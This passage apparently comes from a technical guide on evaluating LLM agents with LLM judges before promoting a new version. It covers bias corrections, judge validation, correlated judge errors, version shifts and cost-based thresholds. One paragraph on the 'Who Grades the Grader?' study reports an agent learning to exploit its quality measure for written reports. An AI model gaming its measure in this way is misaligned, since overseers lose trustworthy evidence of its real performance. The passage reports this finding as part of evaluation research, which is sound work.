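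In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested LLM judging on answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers against which every verdict could be checked. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the judge, it appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

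Correcting both pass rates with one shared set of labels made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to the same wrong conclusion. In mathematics, the judge's error rates on the two models were much closer, and the true difference was only 0.3 points. But with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, further from the truth than the uncorrected 4.6.

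A comparison therefore needs an audit of both versions. In the invented example, the company audited only the candidate's passes, so it can't tell how much the judge's leniency affected the comparison. If reviewers would also have overturned 9 of 200 of the incumbent's passes, the leniency may largely cancel out. If they would have overturned only one, some of the candidate's lead in judge score may come from wrong passes.

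### A bound that corrects for the judge's error

Lonkar turns this double audit into a correction, which provides the allowance for an overrating judge in the acceptance rule described earlier. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the calculation for each measure has four steps:

1. The judge scores both versions on n fresh tasks. Let d be the average lead it gives the candidate.
2. Subtract √(2 ln(1/e)/n) for chance, where e is the error allowance for this step.
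3. On m other tasks, both the judge and the reference evaluation score both versions. Let w be the average amount by which the judge's lead for the candidate exceeds the reference's lead. Add √(8 ln(1/c)/m), where c is the error allowance for the audit. The sum is an upper limit on how much the judge overrates the candidate relative to the other version.
4. Subtract this upper limit from the result of step 2.

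The corrected lower bound is therefore

L = d − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c)/m).

The two square roots come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a bounded quantity is likely to be from its true mean. The audit needs four times as many tasks as the evaluation for the same precision, because the gap between two leads ranges from −2 to 2, while a single lead ranges from −1 to 1.

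For example, suppose a candidate is 0.10 worse than the incumbent, but the judge overrates it by 0.25 and so gives it a lead of 0.15. With 20,000 tasks in each sample, two measures and a total error budget of 5%, the two square roots are 0.022 and 0.044 for the first candidate. If the averages equal their true values, the bound without the correction is 0.15 − 0.022 = 0.128, so the candidate would pass a gate that requires an improvement of at least 0.05. The corrected bound is 0.128 − 0.25 − 0.044 = −0.166, so the candidate fails.

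Lonkar simulated this situation in 3,000 series of ten candidates, each with an even chance of being 0.25 better or 0.10 worse than the incumbent. With a judge bias of 0.25, the uncorrected rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 series, and the corrected rule did so in none. By chance, about three of the 3,000 series would contain no harmful candidate, so the uncorrected rule accepted one in practically every series where it could. With a bias of 0.10 or none, the uncorrected rule accepted no harmful candidates, because the judge's reported lead for them stayed below the required 0.05.

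The correction rejected many good candidates when the samples were small. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, it accepted 53% to 76% of the good candidates, depending on the bias, while the uncorrected rule accepted all of them. With 20,000, both rules accepted every good candidate. The study is entirely synthetic, and Lonkar chose the size of every effect. It shows that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that real judges have biases of this size.

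Another simulation deliberately used an unrepresentative audit sample. The judge overrated the candidates by 0.25, but the audit sample came from cases where it overrated them by only 0.05. With 100,000 tasks in each sample, the corrected rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 series. A company that reuses an audit of the incumbent's answers takes the same risk, and enlarging the audit will not help.

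The bound is also expensive. Suppose the candidate's true result exceeds the threshold by a margin g, and the company divides this margin equally between the two sources of uncertainty. To be nearly certain of passing, it needs

n ≥ 32 ln(1/e)/g² and m ≥ 128 ln(1/c)/g².

With two measures and a 5% budget, e and c are both 0.0076 for the first candidate. A margin of 0.20 then requires 3,904 evaluations and 15,616 audits per measure. Each audit needs a reference verdict on both versions. At three minutes per audit, one measure would take about 780 hours of review. Halving the margin would quadruple these numbers. The tenth candidate needs nearly twice as many audits as the first.

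The figure of 15,616 audits is so high largely because it covers the worst case, in which the judge's errors vary as widely as the scale allows. The simulation also assumes such errors. Lonkar points out that bounds based on the measured variance can be tighter. For example, if the judge's lead and the reference's lead differed by one point on a tenth of the tasks and agreed on the others, one such bound, the empirical Bernstein bound, would need about 2,000 audits, which is still a lot of work for one candidate.

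### Cheaper corrections and their limits

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many judge verdicts with a smaller number of human ones. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overrates the answers in an audited sample:

estimated success rate = p − (1/m) Σ<sub>j</sub> (Ŷ<sub>j</sub> − Y<sub>j</sub>).

Here p is the judge's pass rate, m is the number of audited answers, and Ŷ<sub>j</sub> and Y<sub>j</sub> are the judge's and the reviewers' verdicts on answer j, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size if both samples are random and independent.

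Suppose the judge from the two-by-two table passes 97% of 1,000 answers. Reviewers redo its verdicts on another 200 answers, drawn at random regardless of verdict, and find 8 wrong passes and 4 wrong fails. The judge's pass rate on this sample is too high by (8 − 4)/200, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting that from 97% gives an estimated success rate of 95%.

The standard error of this estimate is 1.81 points. The reviewers' 200 verdicts alone would give 1.54 points, so adding this judge makes the estimate less precise. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's verdicts between 0 and 1, depending on how informative they are. It would give this judge a weight of about a quarter, and the standard error would be 1.51 points, only slightly below that of the reviewers' verdicts alone.

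PPI++ saves the most human work when the judge is already fairly reliable. If an agent is right 80% of the time, and the judge wrongly passes 10% of its bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of its good ones, PPI++ reduces the standard error from 2.8 to 1.9 percentage points with 200 human verdicts. Reaching that precision without the judge would take more than 400.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also cites evidence that it can do worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests. It gave the right sign in biology, but with Mistral Large as the judge it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

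An older correction, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, works backwards from the judge's error rates to the true success rate:

estimated success rate = (p + s − 1)/J,

where s is the share of bad answers that the judge fails. Its attraction is that a company could measure s and J once and reuse them for every candidate. This is the shared correction that failed in Fiedler's biology test. Dividing by J also magnifies mistakes. With a J of 0.18, an error of 1 point in the pass rate moves the estimate by more than 5 points. At the coffee brand, where the gate never reported a defect, the method had nothing to work from.

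Jain and colleagues had more success with reused labels. They used human labels for five models to estimate the error rates of all 14 judges together. Their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. Their method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to another, which seems to have been nearly true for feedback on school programs but was false for the biology questions. A company has to audit both versions at least once to find out whether the assumption holds for its own judge.

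Some corrections need no human labels, such as removing the effect of answer length from the judge's scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this can remove real information. In a set of machine-written summaries, length correlated with human quality ratings, and correcting for it made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. A new prompt that makes answers longer could also make them better, and the judge's scores alone are not enough to separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

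### Validating a judge before it counts

The AGO gate of Zeloni and colleagues requires a separate test of the judge for each new client domain. The consultants first assemble a set of cases for people to label. Thirty cases are enough for a rough check, but the judge must be tested on at least 100 before its verdicts can support a decision. At least 30% of the cases must be in the rarer class, and some should be borderline. Two people label each case independently and then settle their differences. Their initial agreement rate sets the upper limit on what to expect of the judge.

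The consultants then compare the judge's verdicts with the labels at several pass thresholds and calculate a confidence interval for each statistic. The judge can block a release only if the intervals are narrow enough and their lower limits are high enough. Until then, when the judge fails a case, it can only send that case to a person. The result holds for only one model, one rubric and one threshold, and changing the judge's model means repeating the whole test.

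The minimum of 100 cases still leaves the wrong-pass rate quite uncertain. With 30 bad answers in the set, a judge that wrongly passes 3 of them has a measured wrong-pass rate of 10%, but the upper limit is 24%. The set deliberately includes extra bad answers, which makes the share of passes that are wrong higher than in normal use, so a company has to reweight the results before comparing them with an audit limit. The protocol also doesn't require a new test for each candidate, so it would miss a judge that is reliable on the incumbent's answers but not on the candidate's.

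The team tested the protocol on 100 answers from each of the 12 datasets in RAGBench, a public collection of answers based on documents. The judge had to recognise answers that the documents did not support. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, reached an AUROC of 0.603, not far above chance (0.5), and GPT-4o reached 0.783. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current judges. But nothing in the cheap judge's output suggested a problem, because it followed the required format every time and gave plausible explanations.

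Results for the better judge varied greatly between datasets. Its AUROC was 0.883 on a set of expert questions but only 0.620 on legal contracts. With the same pass threshold throughout, its verdicts correlated with the reference labels at 0.62 on one dataset and 0.04 on another. An average over all 12 datasets would therefore mislead a company that works only with contracts. The reference labels came from language models, which RAGBench had checked against human labels, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the reference.

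### When the reference evaluation is wrong

Counting every reversal as the judge's mistake assumes that reviewers are always right, but they make mistakes too. Suppose the invented company's reviewers wrongly fail 2% of good answers and miss 20% of bad ones. If t is the true share of the judge's passes that are wrong, reviewers will overturn 0.8t + 0.02(1 − t) of all passes. Setting this equal to 4.5% gives t = 3.2%. If reviewers never fail a good answer but still miss 20% of the bad ones, t is 5.6%. The same nine reversals can therefore put the judge inside or outside the 5% limit, depending on the reviewers' error rates, even before accounting for chance.

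In one batch of conversations with the coffee-ordering agent, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems. A second check, designed to refute each one, confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22. The invented company could have a second person review all nine reversals in the same way. But it should also recheck some of the 191 answers that the reviewers upheld, because rechecking only the reversals can only lower the measured error rate.

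A faulty reference can also make a system seem to improve when it hasn't. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) studied a loop in which language models improve software tests. When one reference program decided which outputs were right, the loop appeared to beat a single attempt by 10.6 points with one model and 13.4 with another. When the researchers checked the same tests against a panel of accepted programs, those gains became losses of 0.02 and 1.5 points. On a second collection of problems, apparent gains of about 12 points shrank to about 2.

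The risk is greater if the measure itself keeps changing. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves an agent's skills and its quality measure together, for tasks that lack a reliable measure. The measure combines small detectors for particular faults. A search adjusts it to agree with ten reference items, called an anchor, and the team audits it on a second anchor that the search never uses. On programming, database queries and report writing, the agent improved 88% to 110% as much as it did when the same skill-improvement process used correct answers or the best available rubric.

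When the team removed the safeguards based on the anchor, the measure became a detector that no longer checked anything useful. Even with the safeguards, the agent learned to exploit the measure for reports. An independent judge detected this, and the team added one detector to repair the measure. Another judge then rated the new reports higher than the original ones in 77% of the pairs it decided. That result also depends on a judge, so it needs its own audit.

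*DecoEvo* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for a language model that writes scoring rubrics. It accepts a new version only if, on held-out cases, that version does better on at least one audit measure and not materially worse on the others. The audit set still has to be large enough to support the decision. Ten items may expose a measure that has stopped working, but a measure that gets all ten right could still be wrong 26% of the time.

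## Disagreement between judges

Unlike most audits, comparing several judges with one another doesn't require people to read answers, so a company can do it for every answer. *Judge disagreement* is the share of cases on which judges give different verdicts on the same output. In the invented support example, suppose three judges passed or failed 1,000 answers from each version. They split on 60 of the incumbent's answers (6%) and 140 of the candidate's (14%). The standard error of this 8-point rise is about 1.3 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 answers per version, the standard error would be about 4 points, and the same rise could be due to chance.

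### What a split verdict can reveal

Some cases are ambiguous. If a customer wants to return a gift and the company's policy doesn't mention gifts, careful human reviewers might disagree too.

In other cases the rubric is unclear. Suppose it says the agent must "confirm the refund amount". One judge accepts "you'll get the full price back", while the other two require a figure. If the new prompt leads the agent to use that phrase more often, that one line of the rubric could cause dozens of disagreements.

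Judges may also disagree because the answers are unlike the ones the company used to validate the judges. For example, the new prompt might make the agent reply with a table, and one judge might miss information in it.

The disagreement rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, so someone has to read a sample of the cases where the judges disagreed. Depending on the cause, the company can settle its gift policy, rewrite the rubric and rerun the judges on both versions, or validate the judges on answers with tables.

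### Raw disagreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two of the judges assess the same 100 answers:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 82 | 6 | 88 |
| Judge A fails | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They disagree on 6 + 4 = 10 answers, so the raw disagreement is 10%. But two judges who pass most answers will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

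κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each judge kept its pass rate but gave its verdicts at random. Here p<sub>e</sub> is 0.88 × 0.86 + 0.12 × 0.14 = 0.774, so κ = (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) = 0.56. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Another pair of judges might both pass the same 90 answers and each fail five that the other passes. Their raw disagreement is also 10%, but κ is −0.05 because they never fail the same answer. The company can therefore use raw disagreement to count the cases it has to settle, and κ to help check whether the judges tend to fail the same answers.

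Adding judges also makes a split more likely. Three judges that each fail 5% of good answers at random would split on about 14% of them, and five such judges would split on about 23%. A limit on the split rate chosen for three judges is therefore too strict for five.

Neither disagreement nor kappa involves comparing the judges with a reference evaluation, so three copies of one judge could have no disagreement and a kappa of 1 while all making the same mistakes.

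### Shared errors and effective votes

Judges' agreement is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. To measure this, give each judge a 1 for every wrong verdict and a 0 for every right one, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. A panel of k judges then has

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent errors with equal variance divides that variance by k. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, averaging divides the variance only by k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so the k judges have the same effect as that many independent ones. Three judges with a correlation of 0.4 therefore have 3/1.8, or about 1.7, effective votes. Adding judges with the same correlation can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here.

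Correlated errors can make unanimous verdicts much less reliable. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes 20% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all three pass a bad answer 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Suppose instead that they always make the same call on 40% of bad answers and decide independently on the rest, with each judge still passing 20% of both groups. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.4, and all three pass a bad answer about 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 0.8% = 8.5% of the time, more than ten times as often.

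Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured error correlations among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. The judges' majority verdict was correct on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation of independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

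Newer and more accurate judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made their votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. At those rates, when one of the three is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time.

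Using judges from different companies did not reduce shared errors in that study. Frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and small open models was much lower, at 0.07. A panel of six frontier and five open models had 3.8 effective votes, a measure of how much independent evidence a panel provides. Yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% of the three-model frontier panel. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The number of effective votes therefore doesn't predict how accurate a panel's majority will be.

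Shared errors also affect significance tests. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and compared the answers using ten judges' votes. On one category of questions, the result was significant in 79% of draws when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each pair once. The company in the example should likewise treat its three judges' verdicts as evidence from 1,000 tasks, not 3,000.

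### Five ways to use the verdicts

Suppose the three judges' verdicts on the 1,000 answers from each version were as follows:

| Judges who passed the answer | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 830 | 780 |
| Two | 30 | 100 |
| One | 30 | 40 |
| None | 110 | 80 |

The next table applies five rules to these verdicts. The company would have to choose the 10% and 5-point limits before the test.

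| Rule | Incumbent | Candidate | Result for the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86% pass | 88% pass | Ahead by 2 points |
| Unanimity | 83% pass | 78% pass | Behind by 5 points |
| Split on at most 10% of answers | 6% | 14% | Over the limit |
| Split rate at most 5 points above the incumbent's | 6% | 14% | Over the limit |
| Send split cases to people | 60 cases | 140 cases | Hold until people decide |

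A *majority vote* gives every answer a verdict, but it hides the rise in disagreement because a 2–1 vote counts the same as a 3–0 vote. More complicated ways of combining votes may not help much. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers. When Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples per dataset to choose among four voting rules, they ended up with a plain majority on all eight datasets about factual accuracy.

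*Unanimity* is a conjunctive rule that requires every judge to pass an answer, so it reduces wrong passes but can reject many good answers. Here the candidate is behind under unanimity, although it is ahead under a majority vote.

Whether a candidate stays under a *cap on disagreement* depends heavily on the tasks. Judges may disagree on more than 10% of a test set full of unusual refund requests, even for a competent agent. Comparing the candidate's disagreement rate with the incumbent's on the same tasks, with the same judges and rubric, largely removes this problem. A higher rate still doesn't show that the candidate is worse, since the new prompt may have led the agent to attempt difficult requests that the old one avoided. It is a good reason to hold the candidate while someone reads the split cases, but not to reject it automatically.

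*Sending split cases to people* resolves the doubtful verdicts. Reviewing the candidate's 140 cases would take seven hours at three minutes each. Kohli's results suggest that splits point to errors, because the panel was right on 91% of unanimous items but only 63% of split ones. Reviewing every split item would have found about 90% of the panel's errors, but split items made up 68% of the total.

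That figure may be much lower for a panel of strong judges. The accuracy and correlation of the three frontier models imply that roughly half or more of their wrong majority verdicts were unanimous. A company that reviews only split cases would miss all of these errors, so it also needs to audit a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

### When a judge should have a veto

Under unanimity, every judge has a veto. Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, propose a minimum standard for this power. In their system, an agent's own model writes a few judges that assess each attempt at a task. If a judge with a veto fails the attempt, the agent may try again. An optional adjustment uses six tasks with known results to decide which judges to keep. A judge is eligible only if

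P(veto | wrong attempt) − P(veto | right attempt) ≥ 0.

This difference is Youden's J. The condition is a design rule that the paper does not test separately. The stated principle is that a veto must distinguish wrong attempts from right ones, but the formula also allows a judge that rejects both equally often. A promotion gate should therefore require the difference to be above zero.

Six tasks are also too few to establish this. If three attempts are right and three are wrong, a judge that vetoes by tossing a coin meets the condition as printed 66% of the time and would meet a strict version 34% of the time. Asgari and colleagues accept an adjustment only if it also improves agreement on four other tasks without adding false passes or false failures. This procedure changed the judges in only one of five settings.

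A difference above zero may still leave a judge far too strict for promotion decisions. Before any adjustment, the judges in four settings passed 6% to 64% of tasks, while the agent's true success rate was 66% to 90%. That did little harm in this system, because a wrong veto usually led only to a second attempt, and the agent kept its first answer unless the second scored clearly better. In an acceptance gate, a wrong veto can make the company lose a good candidate, so the company should also limit how often a judge with a veto rejects good answers.

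### Why a cap can reward bland answers

Judges tend to agree about answers that say very little. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 tasks are difficult and the candidate tries to solve them. The judges split on 120 of those answers and on 20 of the other 700, which gives the total of 140.

Suppose another prompt makes the agent answer every difficult question with "Please contact our support team." The judges find this polite and consistent with policy, and split on only 15 of the 300. Total disagreement falls to 35 cases, or 3.5%. This version meets a 10% cap even though it no longer helps with the difficult questions. If all three judges failed the stock reply every time, disagreement would be even lower.

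A loop that selects for low disagreement could drift towards such answers, just as selection for a high score drifts towards a judge's mistakes. The company can reduce the risk by also requiring the candidate to pass the task test, and by keeping the disagreement rate out of the score that the search optimises. It should also choose the panel in advance and keep it unchanged, because replacing a dissenting judge with a near copy of another would lower the disagreement rate without changing any answers.

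### When the judge itself changes

A company may replace a judge because its supplier has released a new version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three such changes: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4 and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. The judges scored machine learning research proposals. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

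Repeated scoring by one version gave a τ of 0.68 to 0.82 for most judges, and 0.34 for the older Mistral. Between the old and new versions, τ was 0.61 for Qwen, 0.51 for Gemma and 0.18 for Mistral. For all three models, the two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself.

Replacing the judge with a newer version changed 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Some of that change was noise, since rescoring with the same version also changes the selection. Beyond that noise, the replacement added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each one. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one, so newer judges weren't always stricter.

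Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls before any replacement. It uses examples from the company's own field, including some known to be good and some known to be flawed, and asks three questions in order:

1. Can the new judge still tell answers apart? If it gives more than half of them the same score, or barely separates good from flawed ones, do not use it.
2. Has the order changed by more than noise? If τ between the versions is below each version's τ with itself, rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one.
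3. Has the judge only become stricter or more lenient? If more than 10% of answers cross the pass mark, rescale the new scores.

The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data. The test can also understate a problem. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, 12.5% of the test examples crossed the threshold, compared with 33% of a larger set of proposals. The new Mistral could still separate good from bad in code reviews, so results in one field may not carry over to another.

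An acceptance gate is safest when the same version of the judge scores both versions of the agent. If the incumbent's 7.9 came from an old version of the judge and the candidate's 8.4 from a new one, the half-point lead could come entirely from the change in judge version. A new version of one of the three judges could also explain the rise in disagreement from 6% to 14%.

### Disagreement between candidate and incumbent

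Judges disagree when they give different verdicts on the same output. This is separate from disagreement between the candidate and the incumbent, where the two produce different outputs for the same input. That disagreement shows how much a promotion would change, but not whether the change would be an improvement.

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) studies software that labels network traffic as harmless or as an attack. One gate defined in the paper promotes a retrained model if it disagrees with the incumbent on at least 15% of current traffic. The gate doesn't require correct labels, but it also doesn't distinguish improvements from losses. In the support example, the two versions had different outcomes on 166 of 1,000 tasks (16.6%). A similar rule would promote the candidate whether it had won 96 of those tasks and lost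 70, or the reverse.

The study's main results concern gates that compare both models on a small labelled sample. In one experiment, the traffic had not changed, and the retrained models had learned from 512 examples per class while the incumbent had learned from 2,000. Promoting every retrained model lowered balanced accuracy by 0.24 to 1.70 points on three benchmarks. A gate that required the retrained model to beat the incumbent on 32 labelled examples recovered most or all of the loss. When the retrained models also had 2,000 examples per class, there was no clear average loss for the gate to prevent. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also replayed 13 streams of real traffic in time order, and promoting every retrained model never did worse overall than keeping the original.

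Disagreement between versions is still useful for deciding what to label. When two versions of a classifier are compared, only the cases on which they differ affect which one is more accurate, as in McNemar's test. If they differ on 150 of 1,000 cases, labelling those 150 is enough to find out which was right more often on all 1,000. This does little to reduce labelling for a support agent's written replies, because almost every pair of replies differs in wording.

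## Setting the thresholds, and what strict ones cost

A conjunctive rule rejects a good candidate if even one check fails it by chance. If five checks each pass a good candidate 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five pass it only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. The gate then rejects about two in five good candidates, although each check alone rejects only one in ten.

Real checks are rarely independent. If all five fail the same 10% of good candidates, the gate passes the other 90%. If each fails a separate 10%, the gate passes 50%. A company that doesn't know how much the errors overlap can say only that the gate passes between 50% and 90% of good candidates.

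To pass 90% of good candidates overall, five independent checks must each pass about 98% of them. A 98% pass rate is enough even if the checks aren't independent, because five losses of 2% can't add up to more than 10%. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, apply this reasoning to Spotify experiments that decide whether to release a product change. A change must improve at least one success metric and must not do unacceptable harm to any of G guardrail metrics, which are like the protected capabilities of an acceptance gate. To keep the chance of missing a good change below β, they give each test a *power* (the chance that it passes a change that deserves to pass) of 1 − β/(G + 1). With four guardrails and a β of 10%, each test needs a power of 98%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, raising the power from 90%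 to 98% takes about 60% more cases.

The check on a protected capability can block a candidate that has not harmed that capability. Suppose the support agent may lose at most 2 percentage points of accuracy on delivery questions, and the candidate and incumbent differ on 10% of those questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is 1 point. To pass, the candidate must keep the lower confidence bound above −2, which requires a measured loss below about 0.36 points. A candidate that is exactly as accurate as the incumbent therefore fails 36% of the time. About 2,100 questions would reduce this failure rate to 10%, and 3,400 would reduce it to 2%.

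Companies can also lose good candidates by correcting for multiple tests unnecessarily. When a candidate must pass every check, the error allowance doesn't have to be divided among the checks, but some experimentation platforms divide it anyway. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of two success metrics and ten guardrails. Dividing 5% among all twelve leaves 0.4% for each test, although it only needs to be divided between the two success metrics. If a guardrail passes 98% of unaffected candidates at the 5% level, it passes only 86% at 0.4%. With ten such guardrails and independent errors, 82% of unaffected candidates pass all ten without the correction and 21% with it.

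### Choosing a threshold

A threshold should follow from what each mistake costs. The invented company could set the threshold for its task test in five steps, with these figures:

1. *Name the harm.* "Lower quality" has no price. A customer whose problem the agent fails to solve has to contact the company again, which costs it $6.
2. *Price both errors.* At 50,000 conversations a month, one percentage point of task success is worth $3,000 a month. A false promotion that loses 2 points and goes unnoticed for two months costs $12,000. Rejecting a candidate that is 2 points better costs $6,000 if the next one arrives a month later.
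3. *Choose the smallest difference that matters.* Switching prompts costs $6,000 in staff time, and each prompt lasts about a month. A gain below 2 points doesn't pay for the switch.
4. *Compute the sample.* For two versions tested on the same tasks, the number needed is roughly q(z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)²/δ². Here q is the share of tasks on which the versions differ, δ is the smallest difference that matters, and the two z values are 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and 1.28 for a power of 90%. With q at 16.6% and δ at 2 points, the company needs about 3,600 tasks. A power of 98% would take 5,700.
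5. *Fix the rule before seeing results.* The rule should say what the company will do for every combination of results. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that without such a rule, a company can't control its risk of a wrong decision, and its teams may hold themselves to different standards.

The company's existing 1,000 tasks are far too few, because a candidate with a true gain of 2 points would pass McNemar's test on them only about 46% of the time.

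The difference a check is designed to detect should depend on how much that difference matters, not on what the available sample can detect. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy comparisons because he could not detect a smaller difference with 2,000 test items. He says that this margin reflects the limits of the measurement, not how much harm a loss of that size would do, and he recommends a smaller one where a wrong action would be much worse than a review. A company that can't afford the sample it needs may still choose a larger difference, but it should record what loss it has decided to overlook.

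Standard performance metrics also weight different errors in ways nobody has chosen. Brom studied models that choose among several options and give a probability for their choice. A gate lets the model act alone when the probability is high enough and sends other cases to a person. For a model called Jev, the cut-off with the best F1 score, a common summary of precision and recall, let it act alone on 97.2% of 1,000 Portuguese requests. The model acted wrongly on 39 of them, while only 14 correct answers were sent to a person. That is a poor trade-off if avoiding one wrong action is worth ten reviews.

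If a wrong action costs C<sub>e</sub> and a review costs C<sub>r</sub>, the rule with the lowest expected cost is to act without review when the probability of being right exceeds 1 − C<sub>r</sub>/C<sub>e</sub>. If a wrong action costs ten times as much as a review, the cut-off is 0.9. The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. Applying this cut-off to the raw probabilities of another model, Laya, cost the equivalent of 0.99 reviews per case, almost as much as reviewing every case. Recalibrating the probabilities lowered the cost to 0.79.

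### When most candidates are worse

After testing many candidates, a company knows something about the next one before its test begins. Suppose the candidates' true gains follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the test adds independent normal noise with standard deviation e. Once the company has measured a gain m, its best estimate of the true gain is a weighted average of m and μ:

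estimated gain = (s²m + e²μ) / (s² + e²).

To get the highest expected gain, the company should promote the candidate when this estimate is positive, which means when

m > −μe²/s².

Hu and Tang call this the standard Bayes adoption rule. Suppose candidates are 2 points worse than the incumbent on average, with a spread of 2 points, and the test noise is 4 points. The threshold is then 2 × 16/4 = 8 points. A candidate with a measured gain of 6 points should not replace the incumbent, because its estimated true gain is (4 × 6 − 16 × 2)/20 = −0.4 points.

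Greedy acceptance sets the threshold at zero, which is right only if the average candidate is as good as the incumbent. In this example, it would promote a third of all candidates and lose about 1 point per promotion on average. A significance test at the 5% level would set the threshold at 1.645 × 4 = 6.6 points, regardless of how good the candidates usually are.

About 16% of these candidates are truly better than the incumbent, but the rule, with its 8-point threshold, promotes fewer than 5% of the better ones. Of the candidates it does promote, 43% are worse than the incumbent, because the rule maximises the average gain and does not limit false promotions. Better measurement helps much more than a different threshold. With 16 times as many tasks, the noise falls to 1 point and the threshold to 0.5. The rule would then promote about 64% of the better candidates, and under a quarter of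 its promotions would be mistakes.

The formula needs good estimates of μ and s. Hu and Tang took them from pilot runs in which they also scored the candidates on a large evaluation set. For mathematics problems they had only one pilot run, and the gate based on it finished 5.7 points below greedy acceptance. True gains are also not normally distributed, because an occasional rewrite does enormous damage. The rule accounts for only the current round, although a promotion changes what later candidates have to beat. In Hu and Tang's experiments, calibrated thresholds improved single decisions on fresh items, mainly by reducing the number of promotions, but did not improve whole runs.

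Finally, the rule gives equal weight to losing a point and gaining one. A company should set the threshold higher still if it expects a bad prompt to stay in use for two months but a good one to be delayed by only one.

### Cut-offs that hold only half the time

Many teams set a cut-off at the point where the measured result just meets the target. For example, a company that wants reviewers to overturn at most 5% of passes might set its pass mark at the judge score above which they overturned exactly 5%. But the measured rate includes chance error, which is as likely to make it too low as too high, so the true rate at that cut-off is above 5% about half the time.

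Brom gives this argument for gates meant to guarantee a minimum accuracy among the cases a model decides alone. The usual method starts with the lowest cut-off and raises it until the measured accuracy reaches the target. Brom calls his argument heuristic because trying successive cut-offs on the same data complicates the statistics, so he also measured the result. He treated 2,000 requests as the whole population, drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 from them and set a cut-off on each sample. When the target was high enough to matter, the true accuracy fell short of it in 39% to 53% of the samples.

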